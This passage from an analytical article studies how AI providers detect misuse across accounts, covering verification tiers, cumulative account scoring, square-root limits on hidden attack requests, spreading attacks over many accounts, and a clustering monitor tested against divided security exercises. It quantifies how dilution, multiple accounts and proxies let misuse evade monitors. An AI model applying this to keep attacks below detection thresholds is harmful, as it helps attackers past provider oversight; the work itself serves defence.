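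The bigger difference is that an employer assigns people their roles and can look up their projects, while an AI provider may have little more than a payment method and the requests. Facade also assumes that a rogue or stolen account behaves unlike others in the same role, but a security tester's account used for a split workflow may behave much like other testers' accounts.

### Verification as outside information

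Verification gives the provider some of the information an employer already has. If a company proves that it does security testing, the provider can change both the prior odds of misuse and the baseline. The baseline matters more, because lowering the prior odds tenfold offsets only 2.3 nats of evidence, and if the provider kept the 2% baseline, the tester's innocent work would add that much back in 86 requests.

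Anthropic and OpenAI both verify security professionals, mainly to decide whose requests to block less often. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* replaced its single level of access with three tiers. OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber program in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The program is now part of the Daybreak product line, which gained its Blue and Red tiers in August.

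| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Organizations, for up to 75 users |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Authorized testing of critical infrastructure, such as power grids | Organizations, for up to 25 users |
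| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, code review, checking patches | Organizations and individuals |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Advanced authorized security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Businesses |

The evidence Anthropic asks for depends on the tier. An individual must provide a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie, and an organization must provide its registration details. For Red Team Access, a testing firm also needs proof such as a professional accreditation or public credit for finding a vulnerability. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data.

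OpenAI ties the tiers to particular models. Approved Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, for example, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organization has Red. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized model, requires additional approval. OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak in products that serve outside customers, and Anthropic requires separate approval for work done for clients.

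Both programs would make a separate baseline for members easier to apply, though neither company's program pages describe one. Anthropic's business customers assign access to particular workspaces or roles, and OpenAI's users have to turn Daybreak on for a request. A provider could therefore use the 6% baseline for declared security work and keep the 2% baseline, which detects misuse faster, for everything else. Anthropic also requires members without an exemption to allow data retention so that it can monitor for misuse.

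### False claims, stolen accounts and unverified researchers

Verifying an account justifies a higher baseline but doesn't automatically justify more trust, because programs that loosen safeguards attract people who want to misuse them. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 is a misuser, compared with one in 100,000 among all customers, and the verification check approves 90% of honest applicants and 5% of misusers. About one approved member in 18,000 is then a misuser, which is still over five times the rate among all customers.

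The checks can also fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect identity and use-case checks to prevent all misuse. A correct ID won't reveal whether a genuine professional is misusing the service.

A thief who takes over a verified account gets the looser safeguards and the more tolerant baseline. OpenAI therefore requires individual members to have a physical security key, and a passkey saved on a phone doesn't count. Anthropic requires Defense Access members to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026 it won't accept long-lived keys. At 100 requests a day, a thief could make at most 700 requests with a seven-day key. The illustrative tester's score wouldn't raise the alarm until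 1,750 requests, so the key would expire first.

Independent researchers may have no way to verify the work they do. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets individuals apply for its offensive tiers. A small testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof needs at least two certified testers to get Anthropic's Red Team Access, so someone working alone can't qualify this way. OpenAI excludes people under 18, some of whom do security exercises at school, and doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the companies' role in choosing which defenders get the best tools as a new center of power.

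Verification also makes the same behavior more suspicious in accounts that stay unverified. In the earlier illustration, testers outnumbered misusers by 1,000 to one. If nine in ten testers verify and move to their own baseline, the ratio among the remaining accounts drops to 100 to one. The probability of misuse for an unverified researcher with 6% amber requests then rises from 0.1% to about 1%, even though the researcher's behavior hasn't changed. With the 2% baseline and a score that restarts after each alarm, this researcher would trigger a false alarm about every ten working days at 50 requests a day.

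## How much misuse can stay below the threshold

Even a perfect baseline can't catch all misuse, because an attacker can make the attack a smaller share of an account's requests. Most of the examples so far used an attack fraction of 20%. As the fraction falls, the evidence per request falls even faster.

### The effect of dilution

Let Q₀(x) be the probability that an ordinary request gets the score x, and Q₁(x) the same probability for an attack request. If r is the ratio Q₁/Q₀ and ε is the attack fraction, the score contributes ln(1 + ε(r − 1)) to the account's total. For small ε this is close to

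ε(r − 1) − ε²(r − 1)²/2

Averaged over the misusing account's requests, the first term comes to ε²χ² and the second to −ε²χ²/2. Their sum is the dilution formula:

evidence rate ≈ ε²χ²/2, with χ² = Σ (Q₁(x) − Q₀(x))² / Q₀(x)

The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how different attack requests look from ordinary ones. *Covert Communication over Noisy Channels* (Bloch, 2015) proves upper and lower bounds that both approach this formula as ε goes to zero. The attack fraction is squared because dilution makes suspicious marks rarer and also makes each one count for less. In the illustrative example, an amber mark is worth 1.10 nats in a test for an attack fraction of 20%, but 0.41 nats in a test for 5%.

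The example classifier has a χ² of 0.2² / (0.02 × 0.98), or 2.04. Each row of the table uses a CUSUM tuned to that row's fraction, with a threshold h of 13.8 nats.

| Attack fraction | Evidence rate, exact | Evidence rate, formula | Requests before the alarm | Attack requests among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0267 | 0.0408 | 517 | 103 |
| 10% | 0.0079 | 0.0102 | 1,740 | 174 |
| 5% | 0.0022 | 0.0026 | 6,200 | 312 |
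| 1% | 0.00010 | 0.00010 | 140,000 | 1,400 |

Cutting the fraction from 20% to 5% triples the number of attack requests that get through, but they now take twelve times as much traffic. In general, the number of attack requests k that fit into n requests before the total reaches h is

k ≈ √(2hn/χ²)

which is about 3.7√n here. Twice as many attack requests need four times as much traffic.

The number of attack requests that chance variation can hide grows with the square root of traffic. Among 10,000 ordinary requests, the illustrative classifier marks about 200 amber, give or take 14. Replacing 70 of the 10,000 with attack requests adds 14 amber marks, which is no more than the chance variation. With a hundred times the traffic, or a million requests, the chance variation is only ten times larger, so it can hide 700 attack requests.

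### Square-root laws in other fields

Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) proved the same relationship for hidden radio messages in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*. In their model, a sender transmits by radio while a warden listens for any transmission. In n uses of the channel, the sender can get a number of bits proportional to √n to the receiver while keeping the warden's best test barely better than guessing. If the number of bits grows faster than √n, either the warden detects the transmission or the message can't get through reliably.

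The proof assumes that the warden hears independent random noise and knows its distribution. The warden also knows how the sender constructs the signal, but not a secret that the sender shares with the receiver. If the sender doesn't know a lower limit on the noise, the hidden message has to grow slightly more slowly than √n. To catch a sender who exceeds the √n limit, the warden needs only a crude detector that measures total power, much as a provider might count amber marks.

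In Bloch's version, which is closer to account scoring, the sender normally transmits an innocent symbol and occasionally substitutes another, just as an attacker mixes attack requests with ordinary ones. An inequality from Bash and colleagues can be used to calculate how much misuse is almost impossible to detect. For any test the provider uses, the probabilities of a false alarm and of missing the misuse add up to at least 1 − √(D/2), where D is the evidence expected from the whole history. In the illustrative example, the sum is at least 90% if there are no more than 0.14√n attack requests among n requests, or 14 among 10,000. Between 14 and a few hundred, a provider can catch some misusers, but it must either accept more false alarms or miss many of the others.

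Ker's *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* examines how much data someone can hide across a large collection of digital pictures. Testing each picture separately would produce false alarms on any big hard disk, so the investigator pools the results. Ker finds that the amount that can stay hidden grows only with the square root of the number of pictures. The analysis assumes a fixed number of pictures with equal capacity, an existing detector that estimates how much data each one contains, and estimation errors that don't depend on the true amount. An AI account, however, has no fixed number of requests. If the fraction of its requests that belong to an attack stays constant, the evidence keeps growing, and a well-tuned test with enough memory eventually detects the account.

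In Ker's comparison of pooling methods, counting the pictures that test positive is weakest against data packed into a few pictures, because the count ignores how strongly each one tests positive. Averaging the estimates is equally sensitive however the data is spread. Similarly, a provider that reduces every score to amber or not amber discards the difference between a mildly suspicious request and an extreme one.

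Bash and colleagues explain that the laws for radio and for pictures follow from the same mathematical fact. When two distributions differ only slightly, the divergence between them grows with the square of the difference.

### When the baseline is uncertain

The square-root law assumes that the observer knows exactly what innocent data looks like. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) reports an earlier result that when the observer is unsure of the noise level, the law no longer limits the sender, who can hide a constant number of bits per use of the channel. According to *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (2026), this happens because an observer who doesn't know the channel has to average over all the possible channels, and a transmission can fall within that average.

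Customers differ in the same way. In the earlier illustration, innocent developers' true amber rates averaged 2% with a standard deviation of 0.63 percentage points. An attack fraction of about 3% raises a typical developer's rate by one standard deviation. The account then looks like it belongs to an honest developer whose work is slightly unusual, and more data doesn't change this. At that fraction, the account could contain about 300 attack requests in 10,000, or 30,000 in a million. The number of attack requests that can go undetected now grows in proportion to traffic, unless the provider has a reliable baseline for that particular account.

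The square-root law also requires that no mixture of the sender's other signals look exactly like silence (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015, *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*). For accounts, the law therefore fails if some mix of misusing requests reproduces the innocent distribution of scores. A provider can make such a match harder by scoring several features of each request.

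As Bloch notes, the law also doesn't apply if attack requests sometimes produce a score that ordinary requests never produce, because a single such score is enough to detect the attack.

### One test and a bank of tests

The table gives results for a provider that has tuned its test to the true attack fraction. A CUSUM built for an amber rate of 6%, the rate at an attack fraction of 20%, drifts downward whenever the true rate is below about 3.7%, which corresponds to an attack fraction of about 8%. At a fraction of 5%, this test can raise an alarm only after a chance run of amber marks. On average that takes about 50,000 requests, of which 2,500 belong to the attack. A test tuned to 5% would have needed 6,200 requests, 312 of them from the attack.

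The remedy is to run several CUSUM tests, each tuned to a different attack fraction, like the mixture described earlier. A CUSUM detects fractions down to a little under half the one it is tuned to, so each test can be tuned to half the fraction of the one before. Ten tests cover attack fractions from 50% to 0.1%.

Running ten tests can produce up to ten times as many false alarms as running one. To prevent this, the provider has to raise each threshold by ln 10, or 2.3 nats, which delays detection by 86 requests at an attack fraction of 20%. The earlier four-test mixture, which requires an extra 1.4 nats of evidence, would catch the 5% attack after about 6,900 requests, 343 of them from the attack.

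Not knowing when to look weakens an observer in a similar way. In *Covert Communication Gains from Adversary's Ignorance of Transmission Time* (2014), Bash, Goeckel and Towsley let the sender secretly pick one of T time slots. The warden has to check all of them and raise the threshold to avoid false alarms, which lets the sender hide on the order of √(n log T) bits instead of √n, up to a maximum proportional to n. Because the gain depends on T only through its logarithm, having to search many possibilities weakens detection fairly little.

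The larger cost of a bank comes from errors in the baseline. A test for a small attack fraction looks for a small rise in the amber rate, and many honest customers already have one. With the spread of developers' rates assumed above, a group baseline of 2% has these effects:

| Test built for an attack fraction of | It drifts upward if the true amber rate is above | Innocent developers above that rate |
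|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.7% | About 1% |
| 5% | 2.5% | About one in five |
| 1% | 2.1% | About two in five |

All these developers would eventually trigger the alarm if they kept using the service. Tests for smaller and smaller fractions are therefore useful only to the extent that the provider knows each account's innocent rate. With only a group baseline, the 5% test in this example would already be unusable.

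### Measuring harm before detection

Recall and average run length don't show how much an attacker can accomplish. Engineers who protect industrial control systems, such as those that run water networks, often measure this directly. *Estimating the Impact of Cyber-Attack Strategies for Stochastic Control Systems* (2018) estimates how likely an undetected attack is to push a critical part of the system out of its safe range. It mentions earlier research that compared CUSUM with other detectors by the impact of undetected attacks.

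*On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (2017) studies attacks that leave the detector's alarm rate unchanged. It calculates the set of states that such an attack could reach, then chooses the system's settings to shrink that set. An AI provider could likewise judge a detector by the largest number of attack requests that an account can make, on average, before an alarm, multiplied by the harm each one does. The single CUSUM performs badly by this measure because that number keeps rising as attacks make up a smaller fraction of the account's requests.

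In *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025) calculate the most damage an attacker can do even when the CUSUM is tuned to the attacker's signal. They define damage as signal strength times detection delay. The attacker knows γ, the required average time between false alarms, and chooses how strong a signal to leave. A strong signal is detected quickly, while a very weak one does little damage before an alarm that would have gone off by chance anyway. Damage is greatest at a strength in between, and this maximum grows with √γ.

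Under their formulas, if the illustrative test gives exactly one false alarm per million innocent requests, no choice of attack fraction gets more than about 540 attack requests past it before the average alarm. Reaching that maximum takes about 230,000 requests. (The table shows 1,400 for an attack fraction of 1% because a fixed threshold of 13.8 is far stricter than one false alarm per million when the test is tuned to so weak an attack.)

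If the attacker adapts, making false alarms ten times rarer therefore roughly triples the maximum number of attack requests, from about 540 to 1,700. With a fixed attack fraction of 20%, the same change delays detection by only 86 requests. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026), by the same researchers, confirms for separate observations that the usual logarithmic rule fails when the attacker weakens the signal as γ grows.

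The acceptable amount of hidden misuse also depends on how much harm it could do. Ghafouri and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the threshold and strikes when an attack would do the most damage. They therefore lower the threshold in critical periods, such as when water demand is high, and raise it otherwise. A provider could similarly set a lower threshold for more dangerous kinds of work. If false alarms fall in proportion to e^(−h), where h is the threshold in nats, and harm grows steadily with delay, work that is ten times as harmful justifies a threshold 2.3 nats lower, with about ten times as many false alarms.

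### What hiding costs the attacker

The main drawback of dilution for an attacker is probably the delay. At 50 requests a day, the illustrative attack triggers the alarm after about ten days if it makes up 20% of the account's requests, four months if it makes up 5%, and nearly eight years if it makes up 1%. In that time, the target may fix the weakness and the provider may improve its classifier. At 500 requests a day, the eight years fall to about nine months.

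The price of the requests is a weaker deterrent. If a request costs two cents (an invented price), 6,200 requests cost $124 and 140,000 cost $2,800, which a criminal group or a government can afford. Some attackers pay nothing extra for the ordinary traffic, because the owner of a stolen account supplies it or they do honest work on the same account.

The model's help may also get worse. If each request has to look ordinary, the model gets less information about the problem, and the attacker has to plan the whole task and fit the pieces together. How much this matters depends on the attacker's skill and on how well other software can do the planning.

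An attacker who stays under the threshold of 13.8 can do only a limited amount of work. On one account, a campaign that needs 5,000 attack requests would require about 1.85 million requests in total. That would take about a century at 50 requests a day, though an attacker could use several accounts. A task that needs 100 attack requests would require only about 500 requests in total. Account scores therefore restrict large operations, such as extortion of many victims, much more than small ones.

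A better classifier reduces the amount of misuse that can go undetected. The illustrative classifier marks attack requests amber 20 percentage points more often than ordinary ones. If the gap were 40 points, χ² would be four times as large, and only half as many attack requests could stay below the threshold in the same amount of traffic.

### Harms that need few requests

Some attacks can do serious damage before the account's score reaches the threshold, even if the attacker mixes in no benign requests. In that case, the illustrative classifier supplies at most 0.35 nats per request on average, so reaching the 13.8-nat threshold takes about 40 requests. Lowering the threshold to 11.5 nats, the amount needed for even odds in the earlier example, helps little because reaching it still takes about 33 requests. If an attack needs only ten requests to do serious damage, this score will almost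 never stop it in time.

A signal that is rare in ordinary use helps. The "red" mark in an earlier illustration appeared on 5% of attack requests and one in a million ordinary ones. The next table compares it with the amber mark at the same threshold of 13.8, again with tests tuned to the right fraction.

| Attack fraction | Attack requests before the alarm, amber marks | Attack requests before the alarm, red marks |
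|---|---|---|
| 5% | 312 | About 40 |
| 1% | 1,400 | About 53 |

Diluting misuse with ordinary traffic barely helps attackers against the red mark, because the mark is so rare in innocent accounts that it remains strong evidence even when most of an account's traffic is ordinary. The dilution formula applies only when ε(r − 1) is small, and r is 50,000 for red marks. However, attackers may learn to avoid whatever triggers the mark.

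Even the red mark usually appears only after about 20 attack requests. For harms that need fewer, the provider has to rely on controls that work before any score builds up. It can refuse the most dangerous requests or limit some capabilities to verified customers. It can also look for combinations of requests, since a single match between two requests was worth 4.6 nats in the earlier abstract example.

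### Secret thresholds, random audits and more tests

An attacker who doesn't know the threshold has to leave a safety margin, so keeping it secret probably reduces misuse somewhat. But secrecy doesn't give the observer any more evidence, and the square-root laws apply to every test the observer might choose, including tests the attacker doesn't know about. Attackers can also learn roughly where the threshold is by watching which accounts the provider closes.

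*A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) proposes changing the threshold at random from period to period, so that some periods have few false alarms and others limit a hidden attack. Suppose a provider switches evenly between 11.5 and 16.1 nats, which guarantee at least 100,000 and 10 million innocent requests per false alarm. The average guarantee is about 200,000 requests, the same as for a constant threshold of 12.2. An attacker who wants to be certain of escaping must stay below 11.5 instead of 12.2, a difference of about 26 requests at an attack fraction of 20%. One who plans to stop just below 12.2 risks detection in half the periods. This benefit is modest and applies only to attackers who calculate how far they can go. For attackers who never adjust, detection takes about 60 more requests on average with the random threshold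 than with the constant one.

Random audits select accounts regardless of their scores. If the provider audits 1% of accounts each month, a four-month attack has about a 4% chance of being audited, and an eight-year attack has about a 60% chance. Slower attacks are therefore more likely to be caught, provided the reviewer recognizes the few attack requests among thousands of ordinary ones. But if one account in 100,000 misuses the service, the provider has to audit about 100,000 accounts for every misuser it reaches.

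Auditing accounts with moderately high scores is more efficient than auditing accounts regardless of score. If the illustrative model is right, at most 0.7% of innocent accounts have a CUSUM total above 5 nats at any given moment. Assuming half of misusing accounts do too, the provider reaches one misuser for about every 1,300 accounts it audits above that level. Accounts running heavily diluted attacks are the least likely to score that high, so the provider should still select some accounts for audit regardless of score.

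A provider can also run its bank of tests at each of the half-lives described earlier. With ten attack fractions and three half-lives, the provider runs 30 tests. This raises the threshold by 3.4 nats and delays detection by 127 requests when the attack fraction is 20%.

Tests that look for other patterns can also help. In *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks*, Bonczek and Bezzo (2020) designed a test for false sensor readings that stay within a detector's limits. It ignores the size of each error and checks whether errors fall above or below a reference point more often than expected. In simulations of a ground vehicle, they combined it with a CUSUM that limits how large the false readings can be. A similar test on request scores could detect many slightly raised scores that never earn an amber mark, but it too would require knowing how often an innocent customer's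 scores fall above the reference point.

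## Evidence spread over several accounts

The limits calculated so far apply to single accounts, so an attacker can get around them by using more accounts. In the illustrative example, 500 requests at an attack fraction of 20% carry about 13.4 nats of evidence if they all come from one account, just short of the threshold of 13.8. If the attacker splits them equally among ten accounts, each carries only 1.3 nats. Each account averages about three amber marks in its 50 requests, compared with one for an innocent account, and 8% of innocent accounts have at least three by chance. One of the ten accounts would need at least 13 amber marks to set off the alarm by itself, and the chance of that is below one in 100,000.

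Splitting attack requests across accounts also makes large campaigns practical. At 50 requests a day, hiding 5,000 attack requests on a single account would take about a century. With 100 accounts, only 50 have to be hidden on each, which is possible within 250 requests per account, or five days. The accounts finish with an average score of about 6.7 nats.

If the provider knows which accounts belong together, it loses no evidence when the attacker splits requests across them. Log-likelihood ratios from independent requests add up across accounts just as they do within one, so the ten accounts have a combined total of 13.4 nats. The provider can run one CUSUM on their merged requests, as long as it has kept the scores from accounts the attacker has abandoned. But it first has to find out that these ten accounts, out of millions, have the same owner.

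### The cost of searching for a group

A provider without that knowledge could try every possible group. There are about 2.8 × 10⁶³ ways to choose ten accounts out of ten million. If each innocent group sets off a false alarm with a probability of at most e^(−h), the expected number of false alarms is at most

2.8 × 10⁶³ × e^(−h)

To bring this down to one, the threshold h has to be ln(2.8 × 10⁶³), or about 146 nats. That is 14.6 nats per account, more than the 13.8 nats at which each account would trigger its own alarm. A blind search therefore detects the group no earlier than separate tests would.

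The correction is a safe upper limit because the groups overlap. Still, a population this large will contain very suspicious groups by chance. Among ten million innocent accounts with 50 requests each, the ten with the most amber marks have eight or nine apiece. Their combined total is nearly 80 nats, about six times that of the real attackers.

A link between accounts narrows the search before anyone looks at the scores. Suppose payment records reduce the possibilities to 100,000 groups of accounts that share a card. The correction falls to ln 100,000, or 11.5 nats, and the ten attacking accounts produce that much evidence after about 430 requests in total, or 43 each. A looser link requires more evidence. If each group contains 30 accounts and the attacker controls only ten of them, the provider also has to pick those ten out of the 30, which adds 17.2 nats. The attacking accounts can then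 make about 107 requests each before they produce enough evidence, still far fewer than the 517 each could make if the provider tested every account separately.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) reports the search problem in experiments on distillation, a different kind of misuse in which someone collects a model's answers to train a copy. Khilar hid groups of 50 colluding accounts among real users from the WildChat logs. When the colluders' share of all accounts fell from 20% to 0.5%, one detector went from catching every campaign to catching none. The true group still scored above the threshold at every population size, but the detector no longer found the right accounts.

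### What can link accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company linked accounts to the same campaign. It accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods, behaved identically and sent their requests at coordinated times. Anthropic attributed the campaigns partly through IP addresses, request metadata and other signs of common infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognize as one operation.

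The content of requests can also link accounts. Khilar cites a larger distillation campaign from Anthropic's September 2026 report, in which more than 3,500 accounts were used for more than 151 million exchanges over three months. The accounts were identifiable because they all used the same fixed prompt.

Synchronized timing is weaker evidence when the provider finds it by searching all pairs of accounts, because some unrelated pairs will match by chance. Suppose that two unrelated accounts start work within the same minute on 1% of days, while accounts run by one program always do. Each matching day then has a likelihood ratio of 100, or 4.6 nats. Ten million accounts form 50 trillion pairs, so the correction for searching them all is 31.5 nats, and the provider needs seven matching days to single out a pair. This calculation assumes that coincidences on different days are independent,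 but many honest programs start at midnight every day, and seven matches between two of them are very little evidence of a link.

Once the provider has identified part of a group, the rest is easier to find. When Khilar gave the method 30% of the colluding accounts, it recovered 96% to 100% of the whole group by looking for accounts whose topics varied in the same way. This test set its thresholds in hindsight and assumed the campaign's size was known, so a provider should expect worse results. Still, a few accounts that share a payment card could be a useful starting point for the search.

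A provider can also test whether accounts are linked by slowing down a suspected group at random times and checking whether its work moves to other accounts. In Khilar's simulation, this caught every campaign that moved its work, but it also flagged a legitimate team with backup accounts 82% to 98% of the time. The test took three months.

### How wrong links mislead

People who share a network, a payment card or a topic don't necessarily share a purpose. Suppose 30 students on one campus network do the same security exercise, and 6% of their requests are rated amber. After 50 requests each, their accounts average about 1.3 nats of evidence. Scored together, the accounts total about 40 nats, which produces a false alarm that implicates all 30 students.

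Incorrect links between accounts can also hide an attack. If the provider merges the ten attacking accounts with 90 innocent ones that use the same VPN, the innocent accounts' 4,500 requests lower the combined total by about 85 nats, to about −72.

Accounts correctly linked to each other may still carry requests from unrelated people. Anthropic found a commercial proxy service that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Khilar cites another proxy service that forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. If a proxy service's requests follow the same distribution as those of ordinary users, no test that uses only the requests can distinguish them.

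Some honest groups also behave much like campaigns. Khilar simulated teams that ran a standard set of math problems through a model from three or ten accounts. These teams set off a detector in 79% to 80% of weeks, as often as distillation did. The detector actually measured whether a group of accounts had moved to an unusual topic together, which a customer comparing models will also do.

The provider therefore needs a baseline for innocent *groups*, formed by the same rule as the groups it tests. Khilar used whole past weeks of traffic. Shuffling innocent accounts at random doesn't work, because it breaks up the classes and teams that cause the false alarms. The baseline is especially important when the provider links accounts by the content of their requests. If it groups accounts because they all ask about the same vulnerability, the group will have many amber marks whoever is in it,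 and counting those marks at full value uses the same evidence twice.

### Detecting misuse without naming the accounts

A provider with no links between accounts can still test whether more of them look suspicious than chance would produce. Higher criticism, mentioned earlier as a test on one account's requests, can do this for a whole population of accounts. Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, explain it with a story from the statistician John Tukey. A young scientist runs 250 tests and is pleased that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

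Tukey's remedy was to test the number of significant results. With N tests and a significance level α, the score is

HC(α) = √N × (share of tests significant at α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

which is −0.43 for the young scientist and should be 2 or more if there is a real effect. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (2004) extended the idea by taking the highest score over a range of levels, since nobody knows in advance where the excess will show. Taking the maximum calls for a stricter limit. In simulations by Donoho and Jin, a version that ignores the very smallest p-values needed a limit of about 3.3 for a 5% false alarm rate per set of 125,000 tests.

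The method can detect that some tests have real effects even when the effects are far too weak to tell which tests have them. In another of their simulations, 1,000 of a million tests had a real effect, which raised their results by 2 standard deviations on average. About 23,000 of the tests without an effect would exceed that level by chance, but the statistic still clearly separated the data with real effects from the data without any.

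Suppose ten million accounts have made 50 requests each. If all are innocent, about 600 should have seven or more amber marks, give or take 25. If 3,000 additional accounts are running attacks at an attack fraction of 20%, about 87 of them reach seven marks. The count rises by 3.5 standard deviations, enough to show that something is wrong. But seven out of eight accounts in the count are innocent, and the count leaves out nearly all the attacking accounts. A group of ten attackers would add only 0.3 accounts to the count, so the method is useful against very large campaigns or a general rise in misuse.

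It also needs an extremely accurate baseline. If the amber rate for innocent accounts were 2.05% instead of 2%, about 100 more of them would reach seven marks, a larger increase than the 3,000 attackers cause. Donoho and Jin deal with a similar mismatch in gene data by rescaling the results to their observed average and spread. This might help somewhat with accounts, though customers' amber rates also change from week to week.

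In Khilar's experiments, higher criticism caught at most 1% of campaigns and raised false alarms in 7.5% of weeks without one, when the target was 1%. The method adds up how unusual each account is individually, and each colluding account looked ordinary. Detectors that examined accounts jointly caught 86% to 100% of the simpler campaigns in later weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of tests, but colluders made up at least 14% of the accounts in those tests. Khilar found no usable detector when colluders made up 2.5% or less, which is probably the normal situation for a large provider.

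### A monitor that groups similar conversations

The monitor that Brown and colleagues published in May 2026 links accounts by content alone. It processes each request in five steps:

1. **Score.** A language model reads the request and the conversation so far and rates how suspicious they are, from 0 to 1.
2. **Embed.** Another model turns the conversation into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Conversations about similar things get similar lists.
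3. **Assign.** The system compares the embedding with the center of each existing cluster of conversations. The conversation joins the most similar cluster and shifts its center slightly. If no cluster is similar enough, it starts a new one.
4. **Sum.** The system adds up the k highest scores in the cluster, as in the rule described earlier for a single account.
5. **Review.** If the sum passes a limit, or if the new request is fairly suspicious by itself, a language model reads the request together with the most suspicious earlier entries. It then allows or refuses the request.

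Clusters make the search practical, because the system compares each conversation with a few cluster centers instead of every earlier conversation. They also reduce the statistical correction the search requires. For 10,000 clusters, for example, the correction is 9.2 nats, compared with 146 for a blind search. The disadvantage is that a cluster contains everyone who works on similar things.

For the test, the researchers put the pieces of the divided security exercises described earlier under separate accounts and mixed them into ordinary traffic. The standard monitor in the table below uses the same language model but judges one conversation at a time. A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses at least one of its harmful requests.

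| Benign conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Benign conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100, more sensitive settings | Clustering | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100, more sensitive settings | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

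Pooling cut the share of missed campaigns from 45% to about 34% at the same false alarm rate of 1.47% per conversation. At the more sensitive settings, it also halved the number of benign conversations that received a refusal.

The clustering monitor also raised the alarm sooner, after 25.4 harmful steps compared with 37.2 for the standard monitor. But the standard monitor caught only 68.3% of campaigns in that comparison, and the researchers counted each missed campaign at its full length. Part of the difference therefore comes from the clustering monitor catching more campaigns rather than catching them sooner.

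About 99% of requests needed only the first four steps, so they had almost no delay. Only the small share that went to review had a noticeable delay. Stored data grew in proportion to the number of clusters.

Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They made more than 100,000 attempts from 1,159 user IDs. Related attack steps sometimes landed in neighboring clusters, which delayed the review, so the researchers changed the monitor to consider several related clusters together. Ambiguous conversations also stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers reduced this problem by removing duplicates and showing the reviewer only the most suspicious entries.

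The monitor also unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people who were refused tried variations of the same prompt from other accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, but a longer history within the same conversation stopped helping fairly early. Brown and colleagues write that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

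### What the test figures mean for a real service

A false alarm rate of 1.47% per conversation is high for regular customers. If conversations are independent, 77% of innocent accounts with 100 conversations would have at least one refusal. In practice, refusals would probably be concentrated among people with unusual work, so fewer accounts would be affected, but some of them would run into refusals constantly. Many customers might accept the nuisance of a refused request, but the same signal would be useless as grounds for closing an account.

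The test traffic also contained far more attacks than a real service would. The researchers' example has 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 benign ones, or 100 benign conversations for each harmful one. Refusing 1.47% of the benign conversations means about 400 mistaken refusals, which is more than the number of harmful conversations. If only one conversation in 100,000 were harmful, the same rate would produce about 1,470 mistaken refusals for each harmful conversation. The advantage over the standard monitor might also disappear. Brown and colleagues report that it narrows as benign traffic grows, probably because innocent conversations fill more of the top k places in each cluster.

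The traffic was also simulated. The benign conversations came from public collections of coding-agent and web-chat records, and the attacks were capture-the-flag exercises, in which people practice breaking into systems built for the purpose. The monitor's instructions treated all such exercises as forbidden, although the researchers don't suggest that a real provider should refuse them. The test therefore measured how well the monitor distinguishes security exercises from other work, whereas a provider has to distinguish intruders from security testers, and the two groups might well end up in the same clusters.

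The models were already fairly old, with GPT-4.1 mini as the monitor and GPT-5.2 doing the subtasks. Newer monitors can detect more of the harm in each conversation. Alfano and colleagues trained a small classifier on a model's internal activity while it works. With each monitor set to flag at most 5% of benign records, the classifier detected 93.1% of harmful segments, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a language model that read the text. Better scores would improve the clustering monitor, which uses them as input, but might also reduce the benefit of pooling.

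### Later tests of content-based links

In August 2026, Sun and colleagues raised the more basic objection that similar requests show that people want similar things, but not who will combine the answers. Three requests for three parts of a program look the same whether they come from one attacker with three accounts or from three strangers. Unless the provider can link the accounts in some other way, it can't distinguish these cases by any analysis of the requests.

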